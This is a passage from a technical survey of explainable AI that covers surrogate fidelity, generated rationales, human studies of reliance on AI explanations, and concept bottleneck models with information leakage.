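Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that LIME can't express every cause. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches would explain why. A simple sum can also fit badly even near the original. For "not bad", it predicts 0.71 instead of 0.8. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) addresses the second problem with nonlinear surrogates and measures their average error on 50,000 generated inputs close to the original.

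### What fidelity can and cannot establish

For a network f, a surrogate g and N test inputs,

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. When the outputs are continuous numbers, researchers often use R² = 1 − E[(f − g)²]/Var(f), the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Both measures depend on which inputs the researcher tests.

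Suppose a bank's network refuses everyone who lives in a poor district and accepts everyone else. The bank has removed the district from the data it gives an analyst, who fits the rule "refuse applicants who rent their home". These are the bank's last 1,000 applicants:

| | Rents | Owns |
|---|---|---|
| Poor district (network refuses) | 380 | 20 |
| Elsewhere (network accepts) | 30 | 570 |

The rule matches the network on 380 + 570 = 950 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%. Suppose the bank shuffles the housing column, so that there are still 410 renters but renting is unrelated to district. The rule will then match the network on an average of 164 + 354 = 518 applicants. Fidelity drops to 52%, although neither the network nor the rule has changed. Changing only an applicant's housing status from renter to owner never alters the network's decision, so the rule is unfaithful about renting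 even for the 380 people it correctly predicts the network will refuse.

TREPAN generates cases by drawing each feature separately, which works much like the shuffle. If the analyst had included both columns, these cases would have shown that district was the better question. But Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on ordinary test examples, in which the correlations were intact, so a tree that used the wrong feature could still have scored well. Drawing features separately also produces unrealistic cases, such as a 20-year-old who has held a job for 30 years, so the tree may use questions on network behaviour that will never matter.

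Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee a truthful explanation. If two features are always equal in the data, a rule that uses one will always match a model that uses the other. They then tested whether people would be misled. Their model for predicting which defendants were too risky to release on bail used race and gender. They built a surrogate that instead used features such as previous time in jail, with neither race nor gender, and it matched the model on 98.2% of test cases.

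Forty-one law students each saw either the model itself or one of three surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw this surrogate. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference is large. It appeared even though the instructions had warned everyone that the explanations described correlations, not causes. A surrogate can also mislead in the other direction by including race when the original model does not, as Rudin argued about COMPAS.

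High fidelity lets people predict a network's decisions on inputs like those tested. If the 1,000 applicants were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the rule's fidelity among similar applicants would run from about 93.5% to 96.2%. But fidelity may differ greatly on other kinds of input. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict Californian house prices from the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate had an R² of about 0.65 within that range and in the richest tenth, but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth.

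A surrogate may also match a network's outputs closely yet miss much of what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for a network that predicted medical insurance costs accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network itself accounted for 87% of the variation in actual costs.

Testing a wider range of inputs would expose the rule about renting. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes surrogates that must match the original model on every input in a domain, not just on a sample. Even such a match would not reveal the network's internal steps, since the two "exactly one" networks described earlier agree on every input but reach their answers differently.

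### Surrogates for current models

Researchers also fit rules to language models that classify text. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules of the form "if concept u is present, despite concept v" from models that label content as harmful. For one model, the rules had a fidelity of 0.71 to 0.98 across five datasets, compared with 0.34 to 0.71 for an earlier method. The 0.98 was on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where a rule that always answered "harmful" might also do well.

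Language models can write surrogates too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query 32 models that predicted how stroke patients would fare. Astra's formulas had an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's formula. They were least accurate for neural networks, at 0.941. They were also long, with a median of 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42. Diederich had complained that large rule sets explain little or nothing, and Liu and Yang also say that a clinician couldn't take in such a formula at a glance.

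Liu and Yang had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. This is good evidence that queries can uncover large errors, although the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple program written to find those kinds caught all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count. The checks found no sign of the reported problem in 15% of the 1,089.

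For two of the neural networks, Liu and Yang also let GPT-6 Astra read the weights. The average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. This suggests that reading the weights adds little to a description of what a network outputs. It is little evidence about whether the weights would help to explain how the network works, because the score is based on outputs and doesn't measure whether a description gets the internal steps right.

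*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines internal information with rules fitted to outputs. It studies small language models trained to classify text, for example as spam or toxic. The method translates a classifier's activations into words and records which words appear for each message. It then fits a rule that predicts the classifier's decision from up to 16 of those words. The words describe internal states, so "amazing" can appear for a message that doesn't contain it. On six tasks with two possible answers, rules with a single word matched an average of 76.7% of decisions, and rules with 16 matched 88.8%. Rules based on 16 words from the messages themselves matched 71.7%.

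Gao and colleagues then kept the rules but replaced the real internal states with predictions from a separate model given only the text. Fidelity rose to 91.1%. Also training the separate model to match the classifier's decisions raised fidelity to 93.3%, but made its predictions of the classifier's internal states less accurate (0.655 instead of 0.686, where 1 is perfect).

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines networks that make predictions from tables of data, tests a rule by keeping only the components it names, neutralising the others, and checking whether the rule still matches the network. A rule that fits the full network's outputs but leaves out something the network relies on should fail this test. The test requires access to the inside of the network, so someone who can only send queries cannot use it.

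## Explanations built from separate knowledge or human examples

Some designs use even less of the network than surrogate rules do. They take its answer, then look up or compose a reason for it that people would accept.

### A robot that explains gestures

*Towards A Dual Process Approach to Computational Explanation in Human-Robot Social Interaction*, by Augello, Infantino and colleagues, proposes a two-part design for a robot that greets visitors in the waiting room of a public office. The robot has to notice when someone who has waited too long becomes aggressive and, on request, explain how it interpreted the person's gesture. The two parts, named after System 1 and System 2, are a neural network that classifies gestures and an ontology, which is a structured list of concepts and their properties.

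Antonio Lieto, a member of the team, had already defended this division of labour. Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017), in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, observe that people recognise Fido as a dog quickly, from his bark, fur and wagging tail, but need time and effort to place dogs in a taxonomy. They think that networks suit the quick task and symbols the slow one. They also complain that most systems join the two ad hoc, and propose an intermediate level of representation to connect them. The robot has no such level. It would produce an explanation in the following steps:

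1. A depth camera records the visitor as a set of points in space, and software reduces these to a skeleton, the positions of the joints over time.
2. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next, assigns the movement a label, such as "punching".
3. If the user asks for an explanation, the program passes the label to the ontology. This describes three normal gestures (bowing, clapping and shaking hands) and three aggressive ones (punching, slapping and front-kicking).
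4. The network can tell apart 20 actions, so its label may be one of the 14 that the ontology lacks. The program then uses whichever of the six is most similar.
5. The program reads off the properties of that gesture. Punching is fast and close to the body, like other aggressive gestures, and the hand is closed. To explain why the movement was not a slap, the program compares the two entries and reports that a slap needs an open hand.

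The fourth step could make an explanation false about the gesture itself. If the network correctly recognises a push but the most similar entry is "punching", the explanation will mention a closed hand, although people usually push with an open one. The explanation may also cite information the network never received. For example, a skeleton with a single point for each wrist doesn't record whether the hand is open.

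This position paper reports no test of the explanations. The team trained networks on recordings of nine people, kept a tenth person's recordings for testing, and stopped after ten passes through the data because accuracy was already close to 100%. They describe training on only the six actions in the ontology, which would make the fourth step unnecessary. They planned to put the system into a Pepper robot and to integrate its two parts more tightly, because the parts ran "in a relatively independent way".

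### When the network relies on an artefact

Because the parts are independent, the explanation would stay the same even if the network had learned something absurd. The people in the dataset performed some actions in front of a camera and others in front of a standing punchbag. Suppose that only people who were punching stood at the bag, a metre to the left of everyone else. A network could then identify every punch from the person's position. That link between position and punching would be a recording artefact, a pattern that comes from how researchers collected the data rather than from what they wanted to study.

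Compare that network with one that learned to recognise the movement:

| What the visitor does | Network that uses the movement | Network that uses the position |
|---|---|---|
| Punches while standing on the left | Punching | Punching |
| Waves slowly while standing on the left | Waving | Punching |
| Punches while standing on the right | Punching | Something else |

Whenever the label is "punching", the ontology gives the same explanation, that the movement was fast, close to the body and made with a closed hand. For the punch on the left, this describes the gesture correctly whichever network the robot uses, but it can be faithful only for the network that uses the movement. For the slow wave, it is false about both the gesture and the network.

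The design would improve if the robot measured the gesture's speed itself. Augello and colleagues allow for this, since their example explanation includes a speed X and a distance Y. For the slow wave, the measurement would then contradict the label, and the user would see that there was an error. But the user still wouldn't learn that the network had relied on where the visitor stood. The team aims only to name the properties that are "usually considered to lead to" a classification, and the ontology can do that without any information about the network.

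### Learning to explain birds

An ontology contains only what its designers put into it. In 2016, researchers began to train networks to write explanations by imitating human-written sentences. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, did this for a classifier that identified 200 species of North American birds with 84% accuracy. They aimed to justify its answers and left aside what they called introspection, such as "filter 2 has a high activation".

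Their training data consisted of 11,788 photographs with five sentences each. The people who wrote the sentences were describing the birds, not explaining how to identify them. To produce a sentence, the generator received the predicted species and 8,192 numbers from the classifier's second-to-last layer. It therefore had some access to internal states, unlike the ontology. However, its training gave it no reason to report how the classifier had used them. The program minimised

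L_R − λ E[R_D(w)], with R_D(w) = p(C | w)

L_R falls as the generator gives a higher probability to the words that people wrote about the photograph. R_D(w) is the probability that a separate network, which reads only the generated sentence w, assigns to the correct species C. This reward, weighted by λ, favours sentences that mention distinguishing features of a species, such as the red eye of the bronzed cowbird. Mentioning the red eye would have earned the same reward even if the classifier had recognised cowbirds by the background of the photograph.

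Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the generator, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), for 91 photographs. The full version had an average rank of 2.78. A version that received only the species name, and so gave the same sentence for every photograph of a species, came second at 2.92. Both ranks are close to 3, which is necessarily the average across all five versions. The bird watchers found sentences about a particular photograph barely better than a fixed definition as explanations of a classification.

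The generator could also produce false evidence for a wrong answer. When Hendricks and colleagues gave it photographs of other species labelled as painted buntings, which are brightly coloured birds, it mentioned colours that were not in the pictures. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) addresses this by extracting phrases from each sentence and using a separate model to check whether the image contains what they describe. This catches a mention of a red belly that isn't in the image, but accepts a mention of a real one even if the classifier did not use it.

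### Explanations from people playing a game

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) wanted a program to explain its actions as a person would, without trying to report the process that produced them. They argued that people sometimes make up their reasons too, and that others still learn something from those reasons.

Their program played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, which produced 225 pairs of moves and remarks. The researchers turned these into a grammar, a set of rules for which remark suits which situation, and used it to generate training sentences. They then trained a network to translate game situations into such sentences. Its input was the board before the move, the move, and the board afterwards. The input therefore included the result of the move, which the player had not yet seen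 when choosing it, but none of the values that a program compares when it chooses a move.

The network's sentences matched the right rule of the grammar in 69% to 80% of test cases, depending on how crowded the board was. Always using the most common rule would have scored 17% to 20%. But the right rule was the one that described what a player might say, so even a perfect score would only have measured how well the network imitated what players say.

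Ehsan and colleagues then showed 53 people three robots that performed identical actions. One robot gave the generated explanations, another announced its moves, and the third displayed numerical values. People were most satisfied with the explanations, and one participant wrote that they made it possible to get into the robot's mind. People were least satisfied with the numbers, although a program trained by Q-learning chooses its moves by comparing such numbers.

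Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar with more than 2,000 remarks from 60 players. After every move, the game paused for ten seconds so the player could explain it. The researchers trained one generator on a window of 7 × 7 squares around the frog and another on the whole board. Both also received the frog's position, latest move and remaining lives. In a study of 128 people, participants rated the generated explanations above randomly chosen remarks and below the best human ones.

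Another 65 people compared the two generators. For confidence in the player's ability, 48 preferred the explanations based on the whole board and 15 preferred those based on the window. Participants thought the whole-board explanations showed more planning. Yet a simple learning program can play Frogger well when given only the window, and a whole-board explanation of its moves could mention a log that was never in its input. The preference for these explanations is therefore poor evidence that they are accurate. Humans made the moves in the videos, so the studies didn't include a program whose reasons the explanations could have matched. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) fairly describes the first phase of this work as an "existence proof" that generating such explanations is technically feasible.

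### Right answers with wrong explanations

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected human explanations on a much larger scale. They started from a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, where a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They gave 6,325 online workers the correct answers and asked them to explain why each answer was correct. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" because holding a stick means using one's hands. The workers were explaining answers they had not chosen, like the people whom Evans and Wason asked to justify a supplied solution.

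Camburu and colleagues trained a network to produce an answer and an explanation together by minimising

L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_explanation

where the two losses measure how badly the network predicts the correct answer and the words of the human explanation. They set α to 0.6. The part that wrote the explanation received the predicted answer, together with the same internal summary of the two sentences that the classifier used.

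Adding explanations barely changed accuracy, which was 83.96% with them and 84.01% without. The researchers then graded the first 100 outputs by hand. For the 80 with a correct answer, the explanations scored only 34.68% for correctness, counting partial credit. This problem did not show up in a standard automatic score that compares wording. Measured against other human explanations of the same pair, the generated explanations scored 22.40 and human explanations scored 22.51.

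Another experiment suggests one reason a network can give correct answers with wrong explanations. The researchers trained networks on the second sentence alone, which shouldn't be enough to answer the question. One network still answered 66% of the questions correctly, because words such as "nobody" often appear in contradictions. Another network wrote explanations from the same sentence, and fewer than 7% of them were correct. This is a real example of the punchbag problem. A classifier can learn the shortcut, but no worker would write "it's a contradiction because it contains the word 'nobody'", so a network that imitates the workers will not learn to mention it.

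The researchers also built a version that wrote the explanation first and then predicted the answer from the explanation alone. With an added mechanism for focusing on relevant words, its explanations were right 64.27% of the time when its answer was right, but its accuracy in predicting answers fell to 81.71%. In this version, the explanation helped cause the answer. This may have been partly due to its phrasing, since a separate network correctly identified the answer from a human explanation alone in 96.83% of cases. For example, opening with "Just because" can suggest that the answer is "neither", whatever follows.

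### Uses that do not require faithfulness

Someone learning to identify birds benefits from hearing that a bronzed cowbird has a red eye, even if the classifier recognised the bird by some other feature. In the waiting room, a visitor who is told that the robot classified a gesture as a punch because the hand was closed can object that the hand was open. A person working alongside a robot may also prefer a quick, familiar explanation to an exact one that only a specialist can read. In each case, the explanation has to be true about the bird, the gesture or the situation, and the listener may be able to check it.

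Experiments confirm that an explanation's content can help people, even though they don't always notice. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compares useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which have the form of a reason but convey no information, such as "this move is best because it is the right one". The useful explanations improved performance, but people were equally satisfied with both kinds. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports the same pattern for puzzle scores. A high satisfaction rating, like the one for the Frogger explanations, therefore doesn't show that people learned anything.

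Plausible text can also increase trust directly. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote text to accompany diagrams of how an AI system had reached its output, and people reported better understanding and greater trust than with the diagrams alone. Jingyi Sun found that people tended to report relying on an AI more if they made more use of its explanations, and less if they made more use of the underlying evidence. These are correlations, so people who already trusted the AI may have been more willing to use its explanations.

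### Effects on reliance

Greater trust can help or harm, depending on how often the AI is right. Suppose explanations make people accept an AI's advice 5 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right, and that people who reject bad advice decide correctly. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people will make 3 more correct decisions in every 100, because they accept 4 more pieces of good advice and 1 more piece of bad advice. If it is right only 40% of the time, they will make 1 fewer. Explanations can help regardless of the AI's accuracy only if they increase acceptance of good advice more than acceptance of bad advice.

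*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with maths, physics and chemistry problems that most participants couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Some participants saw the reasoning R1 wrote before answering, or a summary of it. Others saw a case for the answer, or cases for and against it, written afterwards by another model, DeepSeek V3. Each group had 25 people.

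| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | Not asked |
| R1's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Case for the answer, by V3 | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Cases for and against, by V3 | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

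The last column has the most striking result. When people rated how well each explanation showed how the AI reached its answer, they gave the highest rating to text from a model that had not produced the answer.

The evidence on acceptance is less clear. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but each acceptance figure rests on only about 100 judgements. If we treat these as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of one-sided explanations runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18 for accepting wrong answers, and from a rise of 1 point to a rise of 27 for accepting right ones. Overall accuracy also rose with one-sided explanations, from 53.8% to 58.3%. Presenting both sides raised it to 60.4% and looks promising, but its effect on accepting wrong answers is just as uncertain.

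Other experiments had broadly similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, but the difference was not reliable. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looks at cases in which the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. People without experience of AI who received text explanations switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and 73.3% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

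The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users looked at the explanations and valued them, but the explanations did not significantly change how often users accepted the AI's recommendations or how confident they felt. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that fluent explanations of energy forecasts raised readers' confidence without improving their accuracy on any of five tasks. But the readers were language models standing in for people, so this is weak evidence about human users.

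An explanation built to support a given answer will usually support a wrong one too, as the painted bunting colours did. It can help expose the error only if the case for the wrong answer is visibly worse, which it sometimes is. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) finds that explanations increased reliance even on wrong answers, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this overreliance.

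Experience with an adviser doesn't necessarily keep people from being misled either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people learned how far to rely on an AI only if someone told them the correct answers. Without this feedback, an AI that had been wrong on every previous question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The robot's users would have the same problem unless someone checked what the visitors had done.

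## Networks that must decide through stated concepts

Some image classifiers decide from named concepts, much as the version of Camburu and colleagues' network described earlier had to answer from its own written explanation. The network first outputs a number for each concept to indicate whether it is in the picture, and a second step computes the decision from those numbers. The explanation therefore helps cause the decision and can't have been composed afterwards. It can still mislead, because a number labelled "bone spur" may carry information about something else.

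### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea that had fallen behind ordinary networks in accuracy. They split a classifier into two functions:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g turns the input x into scores ĉ, one for each concept the designers named. The much smaller function f computes the decision ŷ from those scores alone. To turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model, a designer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and trains each unit to match labels supplied by people.

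Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify species in the same 11,788 bird photographs that Hendricks and colleagues used, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

With c for the true concepts, y for the true answer, and L_C and L_Y for the errors in predicting each, they compared three ways of training the model:

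1. Independent training fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c) and f by minimising L_Y(f(c), y). The function f learns from the true concepts and receives g's scores only when the finished model is in use.
2. Sequential training fits g in the same way, then keeps it fixed and fits f to its scores by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
3. Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c). The smaller λ is, the less it costs the model to produce scores that don't match their names.

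| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | No stated concepts |

The bottleneck did not raise the error on the X-rays, but it raised the error on the birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Radiologists grade arthritis using the same kinds of concept, so the list of X-ray concepts probably left out little that mattered.

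### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change the score for bone spurs, and f will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the true values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

This tests directly whether the stated concepts affect the decision. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicted concepts and species separately from the input x. It got 16.2% of species wrong, fewer than any bottleneck model, but changing its concept scores would have no effect on its answer. In this respect its concepts are much like the sentences that Hendricks and colleagues generated about birds, which also accompanied a decision without producing it.

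If correcting a concept score improves a model's prediction, the model relies on that concept, but the concept may not cause the patient's disease. For example, a model could use swelling as a sign of arthritis, and correcting the swelling score could make its arthritis grades more accurate, even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

Corrections can also fail. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the X-rays with λ = 0.01, replacing its scores with the true values slightly increased the error. The model's scores matched their named concepts less well, and f relied on what the scores actually represented.

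### Information hidden in a score

Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. In an invented example, a bank's network must decide through a single concept, "debt above half of income", scored from 0 to 1. The bank has always refused applicants from poor districts and accepted everyone else, and the network learns from those decisions. Debt is unrelated to district, and there are 250 applicants of each kind.

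| Applicant | Score for high debt | Decision | Decision if the score is rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, poor district | 0.98 | Refuse | Refuse |
| High debt, elsewhere | 0.92 | Accept | Refuse |
| Low debt, poor district | 0.08 | Refuse | Accept |
| Low debt, elsewhere | 0.02 | Accept | Accept |

Here f refuses anyone who scores above 0.95 or between 0.05 and 0.5. Every score rounds to the correct answer about debt, so the concept is 100% accurate. But the last digit is 8 for applicants from poor districts and 2 for everyone else, and that digit alone determines the decision. A woman who asks why the bank refused her will hear that she scored 0.98 for high debt. That score did cause the refusal, but only because its last digit encoded her district, and her debt had no effect on the decision.

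Rounding the scores exposes the problem by changing 500 of the 1,000 decisions. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage is the amount by which the scores reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the true concepts. In the example, knowing an applicant's true debt leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision, and the score removes all of it. The leakage is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision.

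Joint training encourages leakage, because any information that helps f lowers the total error. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage also happens when g learns its concepts before anyone has chosen a task. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained g to score "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer to both was always no. Yet a second network could use the two scores to classify digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%.

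The scores varied slightly with the images' overall appearance. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main dimension along which the images differed, and that dimension alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes this to the way compressing an image into a few scores preserves some of its structure.

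In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three unrelated numbers were positive, but the model had named concepts for only the first two. If those two agree, they determine the answer; otherwise, it depends on the third. Someone who knew only the true values of the two concepts could rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The jointly trained model did so 99.9% of the time, so information about the third number must have passed through scores that were supposed to describe the other two.

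### Attempts to stop leakage

The digit experiment shows that training g first is not enough. Mahinpei and colleagues also gave a model a spare unit for the missing third concept, but the unit didn't reliably learn it and sometimes encoded information about the two named concepts instead. A third remedy, concept whitening, makes the concept representations uncorrelated. The researchers could still predict each concept from the representations of the others, because two quantities can be related without being correlated.

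Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the decimals, but *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds that models with rounded scores start out far less accurate and improve slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts. The paper instead penalises excess information in the concept representations during training. Accuracy then rises steadily as a person corrects more groups of concepts, which suggests that the decision relies on what the concepts name. The penalty reduces leakage but does not rule it out.

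Even rounded scores can carry more information than their names suggest if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. The pattern of answers can identify the image even though each answer carries little information.

With independent training, f is not trained on g's decimals, so it cannot learn a code hidden in them. On the birds, the independently trained model had an error of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model. Some of the joint model's advantage may come from leakage, since its stated concepts were only slightly more accurate. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues developed a measure of leakage that could help settle such questions, but they validated it mainly on synthetic data (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025).

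Some designers deliberately let extra information through to make up for concepts missing from the list. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests three such models on pictures of invented robots, leaving foot shape off the list. Even when every listed concept was corrected, none of the three outperformed an ordinary network. One encoded foot shape but made little use of it. A model can therefore lose the clear meaning of its concepts without gaining much accuracy.

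### From the input to the concepts

Even a bottleneck with no leakage would explain only the second half of the path, from concept scores to grade. If f is simple, anyone can inspect it and see how the grade follows from the scores. But g, which computes the scores from the X-ray, is an ordinary network, so we can learn that it found a bone spur without learning what in the X-ray it counted as one.

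The bird labels widen this gap. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. A network could therefore score well on the concepts by recognising the species first and then listing its usual attributes, including some that the photograph doesn't show. It would still compute its final answer from the concepts, but it would already have identified the species before predicting them.

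Another experiment suggests that concept scores can depend on irrelevant parts of a picture. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then changed the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. The concepts probably helped because each one applies to several species, which had different backgrounds in training. But the joint model got 6.9% of its concepts wrong, more than twice the rate on ordinary photographs. This comparison is rough because the two concept error rates come from models trained on different pictures.

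Three recent image classifiers are designed to make more of the path readable. Ullah, Zia and colleagues (2024) present CA-SoftNet in *An inherently interpretable deep learning model for local explanations using visual concepts*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) present FaCT in *FaCT*, and Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) present PiNets in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*.

| Design | What the final step combines | Effect on accuracy | What the explanation leaves out |
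|---|---|---|---|
| CA-SoftNet | Matches with stored concepts, and the output of a second network | 85.6% on birds, vs. 82.2% for a plain network and 91.6% for the best classifier listed | Everything the second network contributes |
| FaCT | Activations of concepts that the system found by itself | Less than 3 percentage points lower on ImageNet, a large set of photographs | What the concepts mean, until someone names them |
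| PiNets | Readable features, each multiplied by a coefficient | No loss reported on pictures of simple shapes | How the network chose the coefficients |

### CA-SoftNet and the second route

CA-SoftNet takes its structure from dual-process theory. System-I is a small image network. System-II compares the image with a stored collection of image fragments, such as a beak or a patch of plumage, which a program extracts and people then screen for relevance. To classify an image, the model goes through these steps:

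1. It divides the image into segments and represents every segment and every stored concept as a list of 512 numbers.
2. It calculates how similar each segment is to each stored concept, and converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1.
3. It uses the weights to average the stored concepts, which gives System-II's output.
4. It joins this output to System-I's and classifies the image from the combined list.

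The explanation shows the concepts that matched best. It cannot show what System-I contributed, because System-I works directly from the image and has no stated concepts. Koh and colleagues had warned about such side channels. If the input can also reach the decision by another route, that route may be handling the same concept implicitly, so changing the stated concept no longer shows what the concept does. (The reasoning that a language model writes before its answer raises the same difficulty, since the question is still in the text when the model answers.)

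Ullah and colleagues' results show how much the second route can contribute. On 379 test photographs of skin lesions, System-II alone was right 86.2% of the time, and the two systems together were right 93.6% of the time. Adding System-I produced about 28 more correct answers, and the concepts alone don't explain any of them. On birds the gain was much smaller, from 84.7% with System-II alone to 85.6% with both. The comparison doesn't include System-I alone, so it can't show how much the concepts added.

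People who saw CA-SoftNet's explanations correctly predicted its output about 76% of the time, compared with 24% to 37% for people who saw a common kind of heat map. But as with surrogate rules, these predictions can be right even if the answer came mostly from the other stream. CA-SoftNet's design therefore doesn't guarantee that its explanations are faithful, although its concepts do influence the decision.

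### FaCT and exact sums

Partway through the FaCT network, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as combinations of a few patterns from a learned dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. These patterns are the concepts. The later layers receive only the rewritten activations, so everything that affects the decision has to pass through the concepts.

The layers are also of a special type, called B-cos, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that depend on the input. A chain of such layers amounts to one weighted sum. With u_k for the activation of concept k and w_k(u) for its weight, the score for a category is

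score = Σ_k w_k(u) u_k

Each term is one concept's contribution. In one example, the concept "yellow" contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The same method divides each concept's activation among the image's pixels, so FaCT also explains the step from input to concepts, which an ordinary bottleneck does not explain.

These sums are exact, but they don't necessarily predict how the score would change if a concept were removed, because the weights also depend on the concepts. For example, a score that is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, can be written as 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 3. Each concept contributes 3, but removing either one reduces the score by 6. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance. The scores fell faster than with rankings based on other common measures, so the contributions indicate which concepts the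 decision depends on.

Deleting a few concepts from the earlier layers made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active on every image, and the researchers suspect they represent an average image. They may be essential to the calculation without explaining why the network classified a particular picture as a bus.

FaCT is faithful by construction about which internal patterns, or concepts, produced a score, but not about the names that people later give them. When the model mistook a basketball picture for volleyball, its concepts showed that balls and jerseys had contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores. But for a concept that the researchers described as "limbs", the best name from an automatic labelling program was "flexible". In a study with 38 volunteers, people found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the network's ordinary units. This shows that people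 could see a meaning in the concepts, but not whether it was the right one.

### PiNets and explanations that build the prediction

Lobet and Chiaromonte set a stricter requirement called explanatory alignment. An explanation must belong to the model itself, apply to features people can interpret, and produce the prediction directly through a simple operation. They argue that concept models often fail because people label learned features subjectively. They also reject B-cos networks, on which FaCT builds, because the simple sum appears only after someone collapses many layers into one.

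In a PiNet, the sum is the network's last step:

ŷ = a + Σ_i π_i(x) z_i

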